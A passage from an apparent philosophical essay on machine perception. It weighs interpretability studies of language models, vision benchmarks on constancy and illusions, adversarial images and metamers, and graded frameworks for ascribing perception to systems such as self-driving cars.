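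The lists from a language model and a vision encoder aren't directly comparable, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods. For each caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar lists in the language model. For the matching picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to DINOv2, which had learned from images alone. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours in common:

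alignment = (1/*n*) × Σ |*N*_text(*i*) ∩ *N*_image(*i*)| / 10,

where *N*_text(*i*) and *N*_image(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours for item *i*. If three of the ten match, that item scores 0.3. With the 1,024 captions from Wikipedia that they used, neighbours picked at random would score about 0.01.

Prompting the largest model to see increased its alignment with the vision encoder and reduced its alignment with an audio encoder. Prompting it to hear did the opposite. For example, the caption for a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette originally had a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre among its neighbours. When prompted to see, the model wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours shown were other foods.

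Wang and colleagues plot the rise in alignment without giving figures for it, but they do quantify two related results. Given one "see" and one "hear" continuation, a single direction in the largest model's internal states could be used to tell which was which 97% of the time. They also had another Qwen3 model answer yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, or 55 more correct answers out of 2,334.

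The alignment depended on sensory details that suited the scene. Removing sensory words from the continuations reduced it, and so did adding ten random visual words to each caption. The same prompts lowered alignment when the researchers used only the model's states for the caption itself, so the effect also depended on the model writing a continuation.

One of their examples shows where the extra detail comes from. A caption described people skating on a frozen river, with horse-drawn carriages and a cloudy sky, and the question was whether the artwork was a painting. Without the prompt to see, the model answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. With the prompt, it recalled the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp's winter scenes and correctly answered yes, but this was a guess based on that memory.

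Similar structure is not enough for perception because a system can have it without being affected by the thing represented. Someone who has only read cookbooks might agree with a chef about which dishes are most alike without having tasted any of them. Suppose two photographs, one of a red car and one of a blue car, both have the caption "a parked car". A vision encoder produces different lists of numbers for the two photographs, but a language model that receives only the caption has the same input both times. If it goes on to write that the car is red, nothing about either car caused it to do so. The model is most like a reader who pictures a scene in a novel.

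The resemblance may also lie mostly in what comes after early sensory processing. He, Trott and Khosla, in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that alignment between vision and language models peaks in the middle to late layers of both, where the vision model has moved away from image-specific processing. This would make sense if the two models mainly share information about which kinds of things are alike. Wang and colleagues describe perception as involving both receiving stimuli through sensors and interpreting them in context. Their experiment bears on interpretation, since the model received no pictures or sounds.

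### Keeping track of a line of text

A text-only model receives text, so perhaps it perceives that. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied in detail how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. A person can see when she is running out of room on a birthday card, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers standing for tokens, with no indication of the tokens' lengths.

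Their test texts included the Gettysburg Address with a limit of 40 characters per line. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would have made 42, so the limit must be between 34 and 41. The second line, ending in "continent,", has 40 characters, so the limit must be 40 or 41. Across texts with different limits, the model gave high probability to line breaks in the right places by the third line.

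To do this, it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt the limit was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight were left, so the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, or patterns of internal activity, that together represent the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Animals' sense of number also gets less precise for larger numbers. The average internal states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisted curve that mostly fits in six dimensions.

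The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the width. In a simplified version with two dimensions, we can represent each number as a direction, turned two degrees per character. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, can rotate the direction for the count by 16 degrees, the equivalent of eight characters. The match between the count *i* and the width *w* is then

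cos(2° × (*w* − *i* − 8)).

With a width of 50, this reaches its maximum of 1 at a count of 42 and is about 0.44 at a count of 10. The head therefore responds most when about 8 characters are left. It responds equally when 5 or 11 are left, because both are 3 away from 8. One head in the real model also responds alike to 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the model distinguishes such counts by combining several heads with different rotations.

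The researchers checked that the model uses these states. When they removed the six dimensions that carry the count, its predictions got much worse where a line break came next but changed little elsewhere. Replacing the state for 42 characters with the average state for other counts, without changing the text, also changed whether the model broke the line. Outside Anthropic, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features in openly available models that similarly peak at certain positions in the line, and that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

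Gurnee and colleagues then looked for inputs that would mislead the model. The heads that find the start of a line normally attend to the previous line break. In records of changes to computer code, however, the symbols @@ can mark a place from which counting should start. When the researchers put @@ into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, these heads attended partly to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mostly related to code or used to separate pieces of text. The illusion also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

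They compare this to the Müller-Lyer illusion and its arrowheads, but don't claim that the two work in the same way. They suggest that in both cases the system may be applying what it has learned about a cue where that doesn't hold.

### Does the model perceive the line?

The illusion is the best reason to say that a text-only model can perceive something. Treating @@ as a starting point works in records of code but fails in prose, so the same assumption explains both the model's successes and its errors, as in Burge's examples from human vision. To explain the failure, we have to say that the model's state represents a certain number of characters and that this number is wrong.

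The count is still a poor candidate for perception in Burge's sense. The tokens fully determine it, because each token has a fixed length and the model only has to add up the lengths. In this respect the model is more like the camera with a rangefinder than the one that has to assume flat ground. Its ability to produce the same count for many different sequences of words therefore only resembles constancy. The count is also a property of the input itself, whereas perception is supposed to concern something beyond the stimulus.

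The model also doesn't see how long the line is. In most printed type, "WWW" is much wider than "iii", but both have three characters. A model that counts characters will treat them as equally long unless it has also learned something about typefaces.

The limit on line length is a better candidate than the count. Software wrapped the text at 40 characters, and this setting caused the line breaks but doesn't appear in the text. After two lines of the Gettysburg Address, the limit could still be 40 or 41. If the model estimates the limit, it represents a hidden cause that its input doesn't fully determine. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how closely the model's processing matches this kind of inference. The model might only store the length of the longest line so far, or an average of recent ones, and either could be mere registration. Researchers could test this with texts whose lines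 have the same lengths but whose next lines begin with words of different lengths, which changes the upper bound on the limit, and check whether the model's internal estimate changes too.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model's early layers as perceiving the text, because they do similar work to the early layers of vision models. This is a reasonable description of the processing, but a person's retina also does early visual processing, and it doesn't perceive anything. Matthen would ask whether the model senses the text as distinct from itself. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that track position in a line to place cells, which are active when a mouse is in a particular place, but these features represent the position of a token rather than of the model. Everything the model writes also becomes part of its input, and the study provides no evidence that the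 model distinguishes the lines it was given from the lines it wrote.

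## How do AI models do on tests of perception?

Anthropic's researchers learned from Claude's misplaced line breaks because they traced the mistake to its cause. Most tests of AI vision give only a score. If a model correctly answers 84% of the questions about a set of pictures, we still have to work out whether it could have answered them without seeing what was in the pictures, and whether it could have missed the other 16% despite seeing the pictures clearly.

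### What a score can show

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in psychologists' puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently do expect things to fall, and may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well.

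Sometimes a difference remains even when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak English, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

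People and machines often don't get the same picture even when the experimenter shows them the same file. A network receives the numbers in the file, while a person looks at a screen that may not reproduce small differences between those numbers, through eyes that are sharp only in the middle. The available answers may differ too. Many older image classifiers can only choose a label from a fixed list, so they can't give an answer such as "black and white stripes on a swirly background". A model may also misinterpret the task. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tried ten ways of wording the instructions for their vision tests. Most didn't help, but a short explanation of the concept behind each question raised accuracy by more than 6%. The pictures were the same, so some of the earlier mistakes were not failures to take them in.

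A test can also flatter the machine. The model may have met the pictures in training, together with the answers, or it may guess. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest from *m* options, we should expect a score of

*k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*.

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 60% means that it knows only 20% of the answers when each question has two options, and about 47% when each has four.

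The human score needs just as much care. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. A small statistical choice can have this effect. For their 2025 benchmark, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, had three people answer each question and counted the majority answer. If each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

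0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of cases. A model that scored 80% would then look clearly worse than people, though it would be exactly as good as any one of them. People also get tired during a long test, which, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, an algorithm doesn't.

### Elephant skin, power drills and noise

In the 2010s, image classifiers began to match people at naming what was in ordinary photographs, and researchers started looking for pictures they would misclassify. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People called it a cat, but many networks classified it as an elephant. This tendency to rely on texture is known as texture bias, and it depends on training. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues built a training set in which texture no longer indicated the kind of object, and networks trained on it classified the picture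 as a cat.

Texture bias is weaker evidence against perception than it may seem, because an animal's wrinkled skin is as much a part of the distal object as its outline. The test doesn't rule out that a network relying on skin texture perceives something about animals, even if it is poor at telling them apart. We would have to vary the distance and lighting to find out whether the network represents the skin or merely registers a pattern in the image.

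Adversarial images are pictures altered to fool a network, often so slightly that people don't notice. An alteration can change a network's label for a picture from "orange" to "power drill". Some researchers concluded that networks process images very differently from people. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues that weakens this conclusion. The team put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still made the networks call a cat a dog. The alterations that worked added visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog. At least part of the original difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye, before most of the processing that researchers wanted to compare.

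Other adversarial images look like meaningless noise to people, yet networks label them "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo" with high confidence. Firestone and a colleague showed people pictures like these and made them choose from the networks' labels. People picked the same label as the network more often than chance would predict. Someone who picks "crossword puzzle" when made to choose doesn't believe she is looking at a crossword, and we can't infer from the label alone that the network represents one.

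Results from metamers are harder to explain away. In colour research, metamers are lights that look identical but consist of different wavelengths. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks. They recorded a network's response to a natural image, such as a picture of a bear, then used the network to generate a different image that produced the same response.

Suppose a device responds only to the average brightness of four pixels. It responds identically to (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), a row of stripes, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), plain grey, which makes the two inputs metamers for that device. Any system that ignores some differences between inputs has metamers, including human vision, so having them is not a defect, though it matters which differences a system ignores.

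According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, most of the networks' metamers looked like random pixels, and people usually couldn't tell what the original had been. Other networks couldn't recognise the metamers either. Each network seemed to ignore its own set of differences. Adding slightly altered adversarial images to the training data made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though Feather said the team didn't really know why.

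This matters for Burge's account because constancy also means responding the same way to different inputs. A system with constancy gives the same response to a bear in sunlight and a bear in shade because both are bears. If it responds that way to noise too, we have less reason to describe its state as attributing anything to a bear. An illusion supports Burge's account when the assumption behind it also explains the system's successes, as with the camera that relies on flat ground. A defender of the network could call the noise an illusion, like the lead pellet that fools a frog, but researchers can make a metamer without finding such an assumption, and there is little evidence of one when the noise is different for every network.

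### Do networks have to see the way we do?

These failures contributed to a larger dispute, in which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors challenged the common claim that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. Much of the evidence for that claim came from studies that used a network's internal states to predict people's choices or brain activity. They objected that such predictions can succeed because of something that merely correlates with the real cause. If most of the animals in a set of photographs are furry, for instance, a network that responds to fur may predict brain activity that actually depends on shape. To find out which feature the brain activity depends on, researchers need experiments that vary one feature at a time.

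Comparing accuracy has a similar weakness. If a person and a network are each right about 90% of pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 81% and both wrong about 1%. They will therefore agree on 82% by chance. We can correct for this with

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they actually agree on 85%, the result is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. A result of 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree. Two systems can therefore be equally accurate while making mostly different mistakes.

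Many of the researchers who replied to Bowers accepted that networks explain few of the findings from experiments on human vision. They thought better training would help, such as training on images closer to what people see or on tasks that involve action. Some also insisted that a model of vision must at least be able to process photographs. Bowers and his co-authors rejected this requirement, pointing to older models that handle only line drawings but explain how people use the relations between an object's parts. According to the theory behind these models, vision builds a representation of the distal object, and naming the object is only one use of that representation. Bowers and his co-authors also denied ever proposing to abandon deep networks.

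Networks could still perceive even if Bowers is right. Jumping spiders can see, but they would also be very poor models of human vision, and Firestone notes that a small child would probably do badly on a well-known scale of how brainlike a system's behaviour is. Similarity to people matters most on Taylor's cluster account, where membership depends on shared mechanisms, but even there the mechanisms need only match at the right level of description. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn against assuming that a mechanism sufficient for a visual task is also necessary for it. They found that networks might not need feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, for a reasoning task that others had thought required it.

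Burge gives more weight to the idea that vision represents the distal object, whatever the mechanism, so constancy is the natural thing to test.

### Colour, size and shape constancy

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on 236 tasks. In a typical colour question, the model gets two pictures of the same bridge, one in daylight and one under artificial light at night, and has to say whether the bridge's actual colour has changed. Other questions are about the size of objects at different distances and the shape of objects seen from different angles.

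| | Colour | Shape | Size | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the models | 58.8% | 72.3% | 58.4% | |
| o1 | 82.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.0% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.4% | 86.7% | 75.7% | 70.8% |

(The text of the paper puts GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro above 90%, but the table at the end gives the lower figures. It also labels the three separate scores as estimates of ability. They must be accuracies, because for the first four models they add up to the total if there were 50 colour, 30 shape and 156 size questions.)

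GPT-4o's perfect score for shape is less impressive if it rests on only 30 questions. A model that was right 90% of the time would get 30 out of 30 about once in 24 attempts. Claude's total is lower than all three of its separate scores, which is impossible for an average of the same answers. The total probably counts unusable replies as wrong, while the separate scores leave them out. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark these questions come from, count a reply as wrong if they can't match it to one of the options. The gap is very large for a small model called qwen_base, which scored 14% overall but 40%, 42% and 56% on the three parts. Most of its apparent failure to perceive may be an inability to answer in the required form.

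Sun and colleagues report no human score to compare with these, but Li and colleagues report 90.7% for people, 87.8% for o1 and 81.2% for GPT-4o on the constancy questions in the parent benchmark. The exact questions may differ between the two papers, but the best models were evidently close to people by early 2025.

Larger models did better. Sun and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy = 0.4766 + 0.12 × log₁₀(*N*),

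where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The line predicts 48% for a model with one billion parameters, 60% for ten billion and 72% for a hundred billion. Size accounts for only 28% of the variation between models, however, so two models of the same size could differ a lot.

These scores may not show constancy in Burge's sense, because some of the questions can be answered without looking at the images. In three of the examples that Sun and colleagues print, the question is whether a bridge or building has really changed colour, and the correct answer is always no. A model that always answered no would get all three right. I could also answer the question about the bridge without seeing it, because I know that nobody repaints a bridge every evening. GPT-4o's explanations correctly cite a change in lighting, but the model might be applying general knowledge about buildings at night.

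A better test would ask for an estimate and measure how much of the change in the image the model corrects for. Suppose a model estimates the height of the same person as 1.8 m when she is 10 m away and 1.5 m when she is 20 m away. If it had gone purely by the image, the second estimate would have been 0.9 m. In the series of cameras that runs from no correction (*w* = 0) to full constancy (*w* = 1), this model would have

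*w* = 1 − log₂(1.8 / 1.5) ≈ 0.74.

Researchers could apply the same measure to states inside the vision encoder, which can't consult the question or reason about it in words.

Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have real constancy or only reproduce regularities in their training data. They suggest that shape constancy, the easiest kind for most models, may rest on simple geometric regularities. For Buccella, this would not rule out real constancy, since she thinks constancy consists in tracking relations that stay the same. Burge would ask whether the model uses those relations to represent the object's shape or only responds to them.

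### Would the answer change if the picture did?

We can separate seeing from knowing by keeping the question and changing the picture so that the correct answer is reversed. Li and colleagues did this with 45 of their questions and call the method concept hacking. In one example, a bridge seems to narrow as it recedes. The narrowing is only an effect of perspective in the original picture, but in the altered version the bridge actually gets narrower.

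A model that answers from its knowledge of bridges will get the original right and the altered version wrong. A model that goes by the outline in the image will say both times that the bridge narrows, so it will get the original wrong and the altered version right. Only a model that distinguishes the bridge (the distal object) from its image (the proximal stimulus) should reliably get both right. Scoring the answers in pairs also helps expose guessing, because random answers to yes-or-no questions get half of the questions right on average, but only a quarter of the pairs.

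Some models did well on the original questions and worse than chance on the altered versions, including GPT-4o, one of the best performers on the whole benchmark. Others did badly on the originals and well on the altered versions. Most were above chance on both. People did about equally well on the two versions, but almost no models did. Larger models were no less likely to depend on one of the two shortcuts. With only 45 pairs spread over a dozen abilities, we can't estimate how often a particular model's constancy answers depend on the picture. But the results do show that a high score on the original questions is weak evidence that a model sees what they ask about.

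Visual illusions need the same treatment, because a model could give the correct answer about the Müller-Lyer lines either by measuring them or by recalling a psychology textbook. Suppose the arrowheads make line A look 10% longer than it is. We can then draw line B at different lengths and compare the answers with what each explanation predicts:

| Figure | Measures the lines | Has the illusion | Recalls the textbook |
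|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equal | equal | A longer | equal |
| B 10% longer | B longer | equal | equal |
| B 30% longer | B longer | B longer | equal |

Many of the models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* belong in the last column, so their answers fail Beck's test of stimulus-dependence. If a model belonged in the middle column, its mistakes would be better evidence of perception than accurate answers, because the mistakes would suggest that it estimates length by a rule that usually works, as Burge thinks human vision does.

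Older image classifiers showed some human illusions and not others. Firestone reports Ward's suggestion that a network might report a different feature from the one being tested. People can do this too, since someone who says that two lines in an illusion are equal may mean that they look equal or that she knows they are.

### Towers, billiard balls and astronauts

A wrong answer is even harder to interpret when it follows a longer chain of thought. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, with existing experiments on how people understand physics, causes and each other's preferences. Before each difficult question, the study asked easy ones about the same picture, which helps to separate seeing from reasoning.

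The first pictures were photographs of towers made of two to four coloured wooden blocks. The models almost always knew the colour of the background. Most did noticeably worse when asked to list the blocks' colours from top to bottom, though GPT-4V and Claude 3 did not. Only those two seemed to beat chance when asked whether the tower was stable, and only GPT-4V's lead over chance was statistically significant. But people were right only about 66% of the time, so even a model that guessed would not score far below them.

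Other pictures showed larger towers of 6 to 19 blocks. Even the best model's count was off by more than one block on average, but GPT-4V and a small model, Fuyu, did better than a simple baseline at predicting how many blocks would fall if one was removed. Asked to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible a particular block was for keeping the others up, Claude 3 always answered 100 and two other models always answered 50.

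A constant answer can't depend on the picture, but the model may still have seen the blocks and been unable to use the scale. Fuyu gave a more revealing constant answer in an experiment with two moving balls. It always described the white background as pink, probably because the question mentioned a pink gate, so it seems to have answered from the words instead of the picture.

In another experiment, an astronaut crossed different kinds of terrain to pick up care packages. If she takes a long way round to avoid some terrain, we can infer that she finds it hard to cross. The models' judgements of how hard she found each terrain and how much she valued each package were only weakly related to people's.

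Naming the background colour and counting blocks or packages clearly involve perception. Judging stability is a borderline case, since a tower can look as though it is about to fall before we think about it. Working out what would have happened without one of the balls, or what the astronaut prefers, requires reasoning about things that aren't in the picture. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that none of the models matched people in any of the areas. The results on the easy questions are the useful ones for judging perception, and they are mixed. The models named colours well, counted poorly and, in one case, ignored the picture.

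In a similar experiment, Gao and colleagues tested whether models reasoned badly about physics because they had misperceived the scene. They compared the accuracy of predictions on all scenes with the accuracy on scenes that the model had first perceived correctly. For GPT-4o, the difference was −1.1 percentage points for collisions, 1.7 for sliding objects and 3.6 for falling ones. Better perception would therefore have helped very little, and the models failed mostly at predicting what would happen next.

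### Which failures have gone?

Gao and colleagues made their pictures with simulators, so they could change one thing, such as an object's colour, and keep the rest of the scene fixed. They first tested models from 2024 and early 2025, then added stronger ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the earlier models' failures disappeared in the stronger models. In comparing the sizes of objects, GPT-4o scored 88% and the stronger models scored between 92% and 100%, against 93% for people. In judging the relative positions of objects, the best earlier models scored 71 to 73%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 to 97%. The stronger models answered only 100 questions per task, and people answered 50, so a difference of a few points between them could easily be chance. But the improvement over the earlier models is too large to be chance.

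No model scored above 70% on locating objects by combining several views, while people scored above 90%. This bears on Matthen's account, on which perceivers sense things as separate from themselves by placing them in a space that they also occupy. A model can report that a cup is left of a plate by using their positions in a single picture, but to combine two views it has to work out where each was taken from. The low scores are what we would expect if models had no map of the space, though they don't prove it.

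Another task bears on O'Regan and Noë's idea that seeing is knowing how sensations change with movement. In a driving simulator, the models had to pick out what the scene would look like after an action such as turning left. GPT-4o was right 60% of the time, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 81% and 85%, and people 98%. The models had clearly learned something about how views change, but they did not do the moving, and O'Regan and Noë are describing a skill that the perceiver has mastered by acting.

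The models did worst on motion and time. Almost all the models in the first group were near chance at telling one path of movement from another, and the stronger models were hardly better than the earlier ones at judging how long something lasted. The models also tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones. Human vision also lets one feature distort another, as when a grey card looks white because nothing brighter is in view, so this mistake isn't evidence against perception as such. It would count as an illusion in Burge's sense if we could find a rule that explains both the mistake and the models' correct judgements of speed. But if the models make it only because blue things happened to move faster in the training data, they have learned a coincidence.

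All these scores come from models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 get wrong. The pace of improvement is a reason to expect that some of the gaps have since closed. For example, the fairly small model that Zhang tested in 2026 was far better than an older one at matching points between two views. It still often failed to match simple drawn shapes, partly because it didn't use all the information it had.

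Networks have long had difficulty judging whether two shapes are the same. Firestone uses this as his example of a difference between people and machines that survives fair testing. In one study, nine image networks performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network had still not beaten chance after a million. Firestone checked the usual alternative explanations. Blurry human eyesight can't explain why people did better, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. But these networks were of an older type and learned the task from scratch, so the result may not hold for vision-language models.

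Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, set image networks a related problem. They filled pictures with random black and white pixels and hid the outline of a square in each. In half of the pictures the outline was complete, and in the other half one of its pixels had the wrong colour. Neither texture nor the total number of white pixels helps to tell the two kinds apart, because a difference of one pixel is small compared with the random variation. A random picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 5,000 white ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50 (√10,000 / 2).

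The networks did well on small pictures, but above a certain size their accuracy collapsed to about 50%. More training data and larger networks only raised the size at which this happened. Vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, failed at smaller sizes than older networks that work outwards from small neighbourhoods. So the ability to compare distant parts is evidently not enough to see a shape as a whole.

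Peng and colleagues conclude that the networks don't truly see the square. They add that what we can't describe in language can't become a meaningful visual object for us. By that standard, babies and jumping spiders, which have no language, could not see meaningful objects. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that these networks did not learn to check whether a large outline was complete when no small neighbourhood of pixels contained the answer. A person glancing at a large field of noise might also miss one wrong pixel, but she could still find it by tracing the outline with her finger. A fair comparison would therefore have to give the network some way to look again.

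## How should a graded attribution of perception be made?

Looking again and seeing sharply are different abilities, so it makes sense to rate them separately. Birch, Schnell and Clayton do something similar for animal consciousness, and we could do it for machine perception. But first we need to justify describing machines in these terms at all.

### What entitles us to describe a machine this way?

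In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) held that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something if this tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us to understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. His simplest example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that the example is partly a provocation.

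We can apply the first condition to perception. If we say a pedestrian sees a bollard, we imply that she can walk round it, point to it and remember where it is when a van hides it. If we say a delivery robot sees the bollard, perhaps it follows only that the robot can go round it. The statement is then accurate about one ability and misleading about the others, which is a good reason to list the abilities the robot has. McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine had a mind, because the machines of his day had "rather varied little minds".

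The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed something similar in 1971. We could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out the best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He later argued that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, it really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

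A realist about the mind will object that a description can be useful without being true. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as lights on a huge sphere that turns around the earth, but there is no such sphere. Similarly, we might correctly predict that the robot will brake by assuming that it sees the person, even if nothing in the robot represents a person.

Suppose two robots brake in exactly the same situations. One estimates how far away people are, while the other looks up each camera picture in a table that lists every possible picture and says whether to brake. The intentional stance works equally well for both, although only the first estimates a distance. In practice nobody could build the second robot, because even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible forms. A robot that brakes correctly in new situations must therefore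 be working something out. But that might be how fast the person's image is growing rather than how far away the person is, and we may have to look inside the robot to find out.

McCarthy didn't rely on behaviour alone either. He preferred definitions that refer to a system's internal structure, partly because one mental state can stop another from showing, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so. He also argued that the beliefs we ascribe to a system should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new information, and lead to actions that serve the goals we ascribe to it. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. On his criteria, we should not ascribe any beliefs to stones.

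An ascription can also turn out to be false. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither was true. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Ascribing a belief to a machine can therefore imply something we can check about what is going on inside it, though this won't satisfy a realist who thinks thermostats have no beliefs at all.

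### Five signs of perception in a self-driving car

Stanbury argues that perception may be what the philosopher Mark Johnston calls a manifest kind, which we identify by how its members appear and not by what they are made of. A gold ring stops being a ring if someone rolls it into a ball, though the gold is still there. For perception, Stanbury thinks that the appearance that matters is intentional coordination, the ability to direct one's own actions by what one senses. He looks for it using five indicators, and applies them to Waymo's cars:

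| Indicator | What it requires | Stanbury's evidence about the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | combining what the system senses with what it remembers | comparing a live map with a stored one to tell pedestrians from fixed objects |
| Flexible behaviour | responding in different ways as the situation demands | slowing down, swerving or braking hard when someone runs into the road |
| Goal-directed behaviour | acting to bring about a result | improvising to reach a destination |
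| No bypassing | being able to override a response | interrupting the journey to avoid hitting someone |
| Self-prompting | acting without being told to | taking another route when the first is blocked |

He finds self-prompting "a little harder to evaluate" because people programmed the cars. He concludes that the cars perceive, although they are almost certainly not conscious. He also concludes that the spiders that planned detours perceive, but leaves open whether they are conscious.

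The evidence about the cars is too thin to support this verdict. Much of it comes from a 2011 article about Google's self-driving car, which later became Waymo, and Stanbury refers readers to Waymo's own website for more. To show that the cars yield to pedestrians and change route when a street is blocked, he cites the 2019 version of *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), by Jaime Fisac and colleagues. But that paper's results come from simulating one autonomous car and one human-driven vehicle on a straight two-lane highway. They concern how a car should plan around another driver, not whether a real car notices pedestrians or blocked streets. Waymo's cars may well do everything Stanbury says, but we would need tests of those cars to know.

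Stanbury is also stricter with people than with cars. He denies that DF, the patient who could post letters through a slot but not report its angle, perceives the rocks she avoids on a walk. His reason is that her visual system guides her feet independently of her choices, so she couldn't decide to step on a rock if she wanted to. A car's emergency brake might likewise work independently of the software that plans the drive, in which case a car that stops for a child is like DF avoiding a rock. If the planning software uses the child's position to choose between stopping and swerving, the case for perception is much stronger.

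These two cars would look the same from the pavement. Stanbury can reply that he means how a system would appear to an expert with all the relevant information, which could include how the brakes work. But then the hidden structure matters, and being a perceiver is less like being a ring than he suggests.

Stanbury also offers a graded scale, on which a system can score up to 6 points each for integration, flexibility and goal-directedness, and up to 4 each for no bypassing and self-prompting. A total of 16 out of 26 is enough for perception. He doesn't score the cars. If we gave a car 4 points for each of the first three indicators and 2 for no bypassing, it would have 14 points, so whether it counts as perceiving would depend on its score for self-prompting, the indicator that Stanbury found hardest to judge.

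The unequal maximums also implicitly give some indicators more weight than others. A system that scored 6, 6, 4, 0 and 0 would just pass, with 62% of the available points. If all five indicators counted equally, it would get 53% and fail. A system with no integration could still pass, with as many as 20 points, though this may be rare because Stanbury says that integration helps a system satisfy the other indicators.

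### Profiles instead of totals

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose to rate artificial systems without adding up the ratings. They rate awareness, by which they mean how well a system can handle information, keep it and draw on it in pursuing its goals. They chose the word because it doesn't commit them to any view about consciousness, and because people readily describe one system as more aware than another. Each system gets a profile on five dimensions, which they call provisional:

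- Spatial awareness is the use of distances, directions and other spatial relations to guide action.
- Temporal awareness is the same for duration, order and change.
- Self-awareness, in the minimal sense they intend, is monitoring one's own physical state, for instance to detect damage.
- Metacognitive awareness is monitoring one's own processing, for instance to judge how confident to be.
- Agentive awareness is recognising which actions are possible and adjusting one's own actions accordingly.

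They set four requirements for any such evaluation. It must suit the system's domain, because a swarm of firefighting drones and a program that reads medical scans need different information. It must keep the dimensions separate. It must work at any scale, because we may learn little about the swarm by testing each drone individually. It must also predict how well a system will do on particular tasks while measuring abilities that extend beyond them.

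An ability, in their sense, is reliable success that isn't due to coincidence. A robot that reaches its destination once has not shown that it can navigate. Testers would have to give it several tasks with different obstacles and lighting, then measure how consistently it succeeds, how well it copes with disturbances and how far its success extends to new conditions. A thermostat isn't aware in this sense, because it can't adapt its response or combine the temperature with other information.

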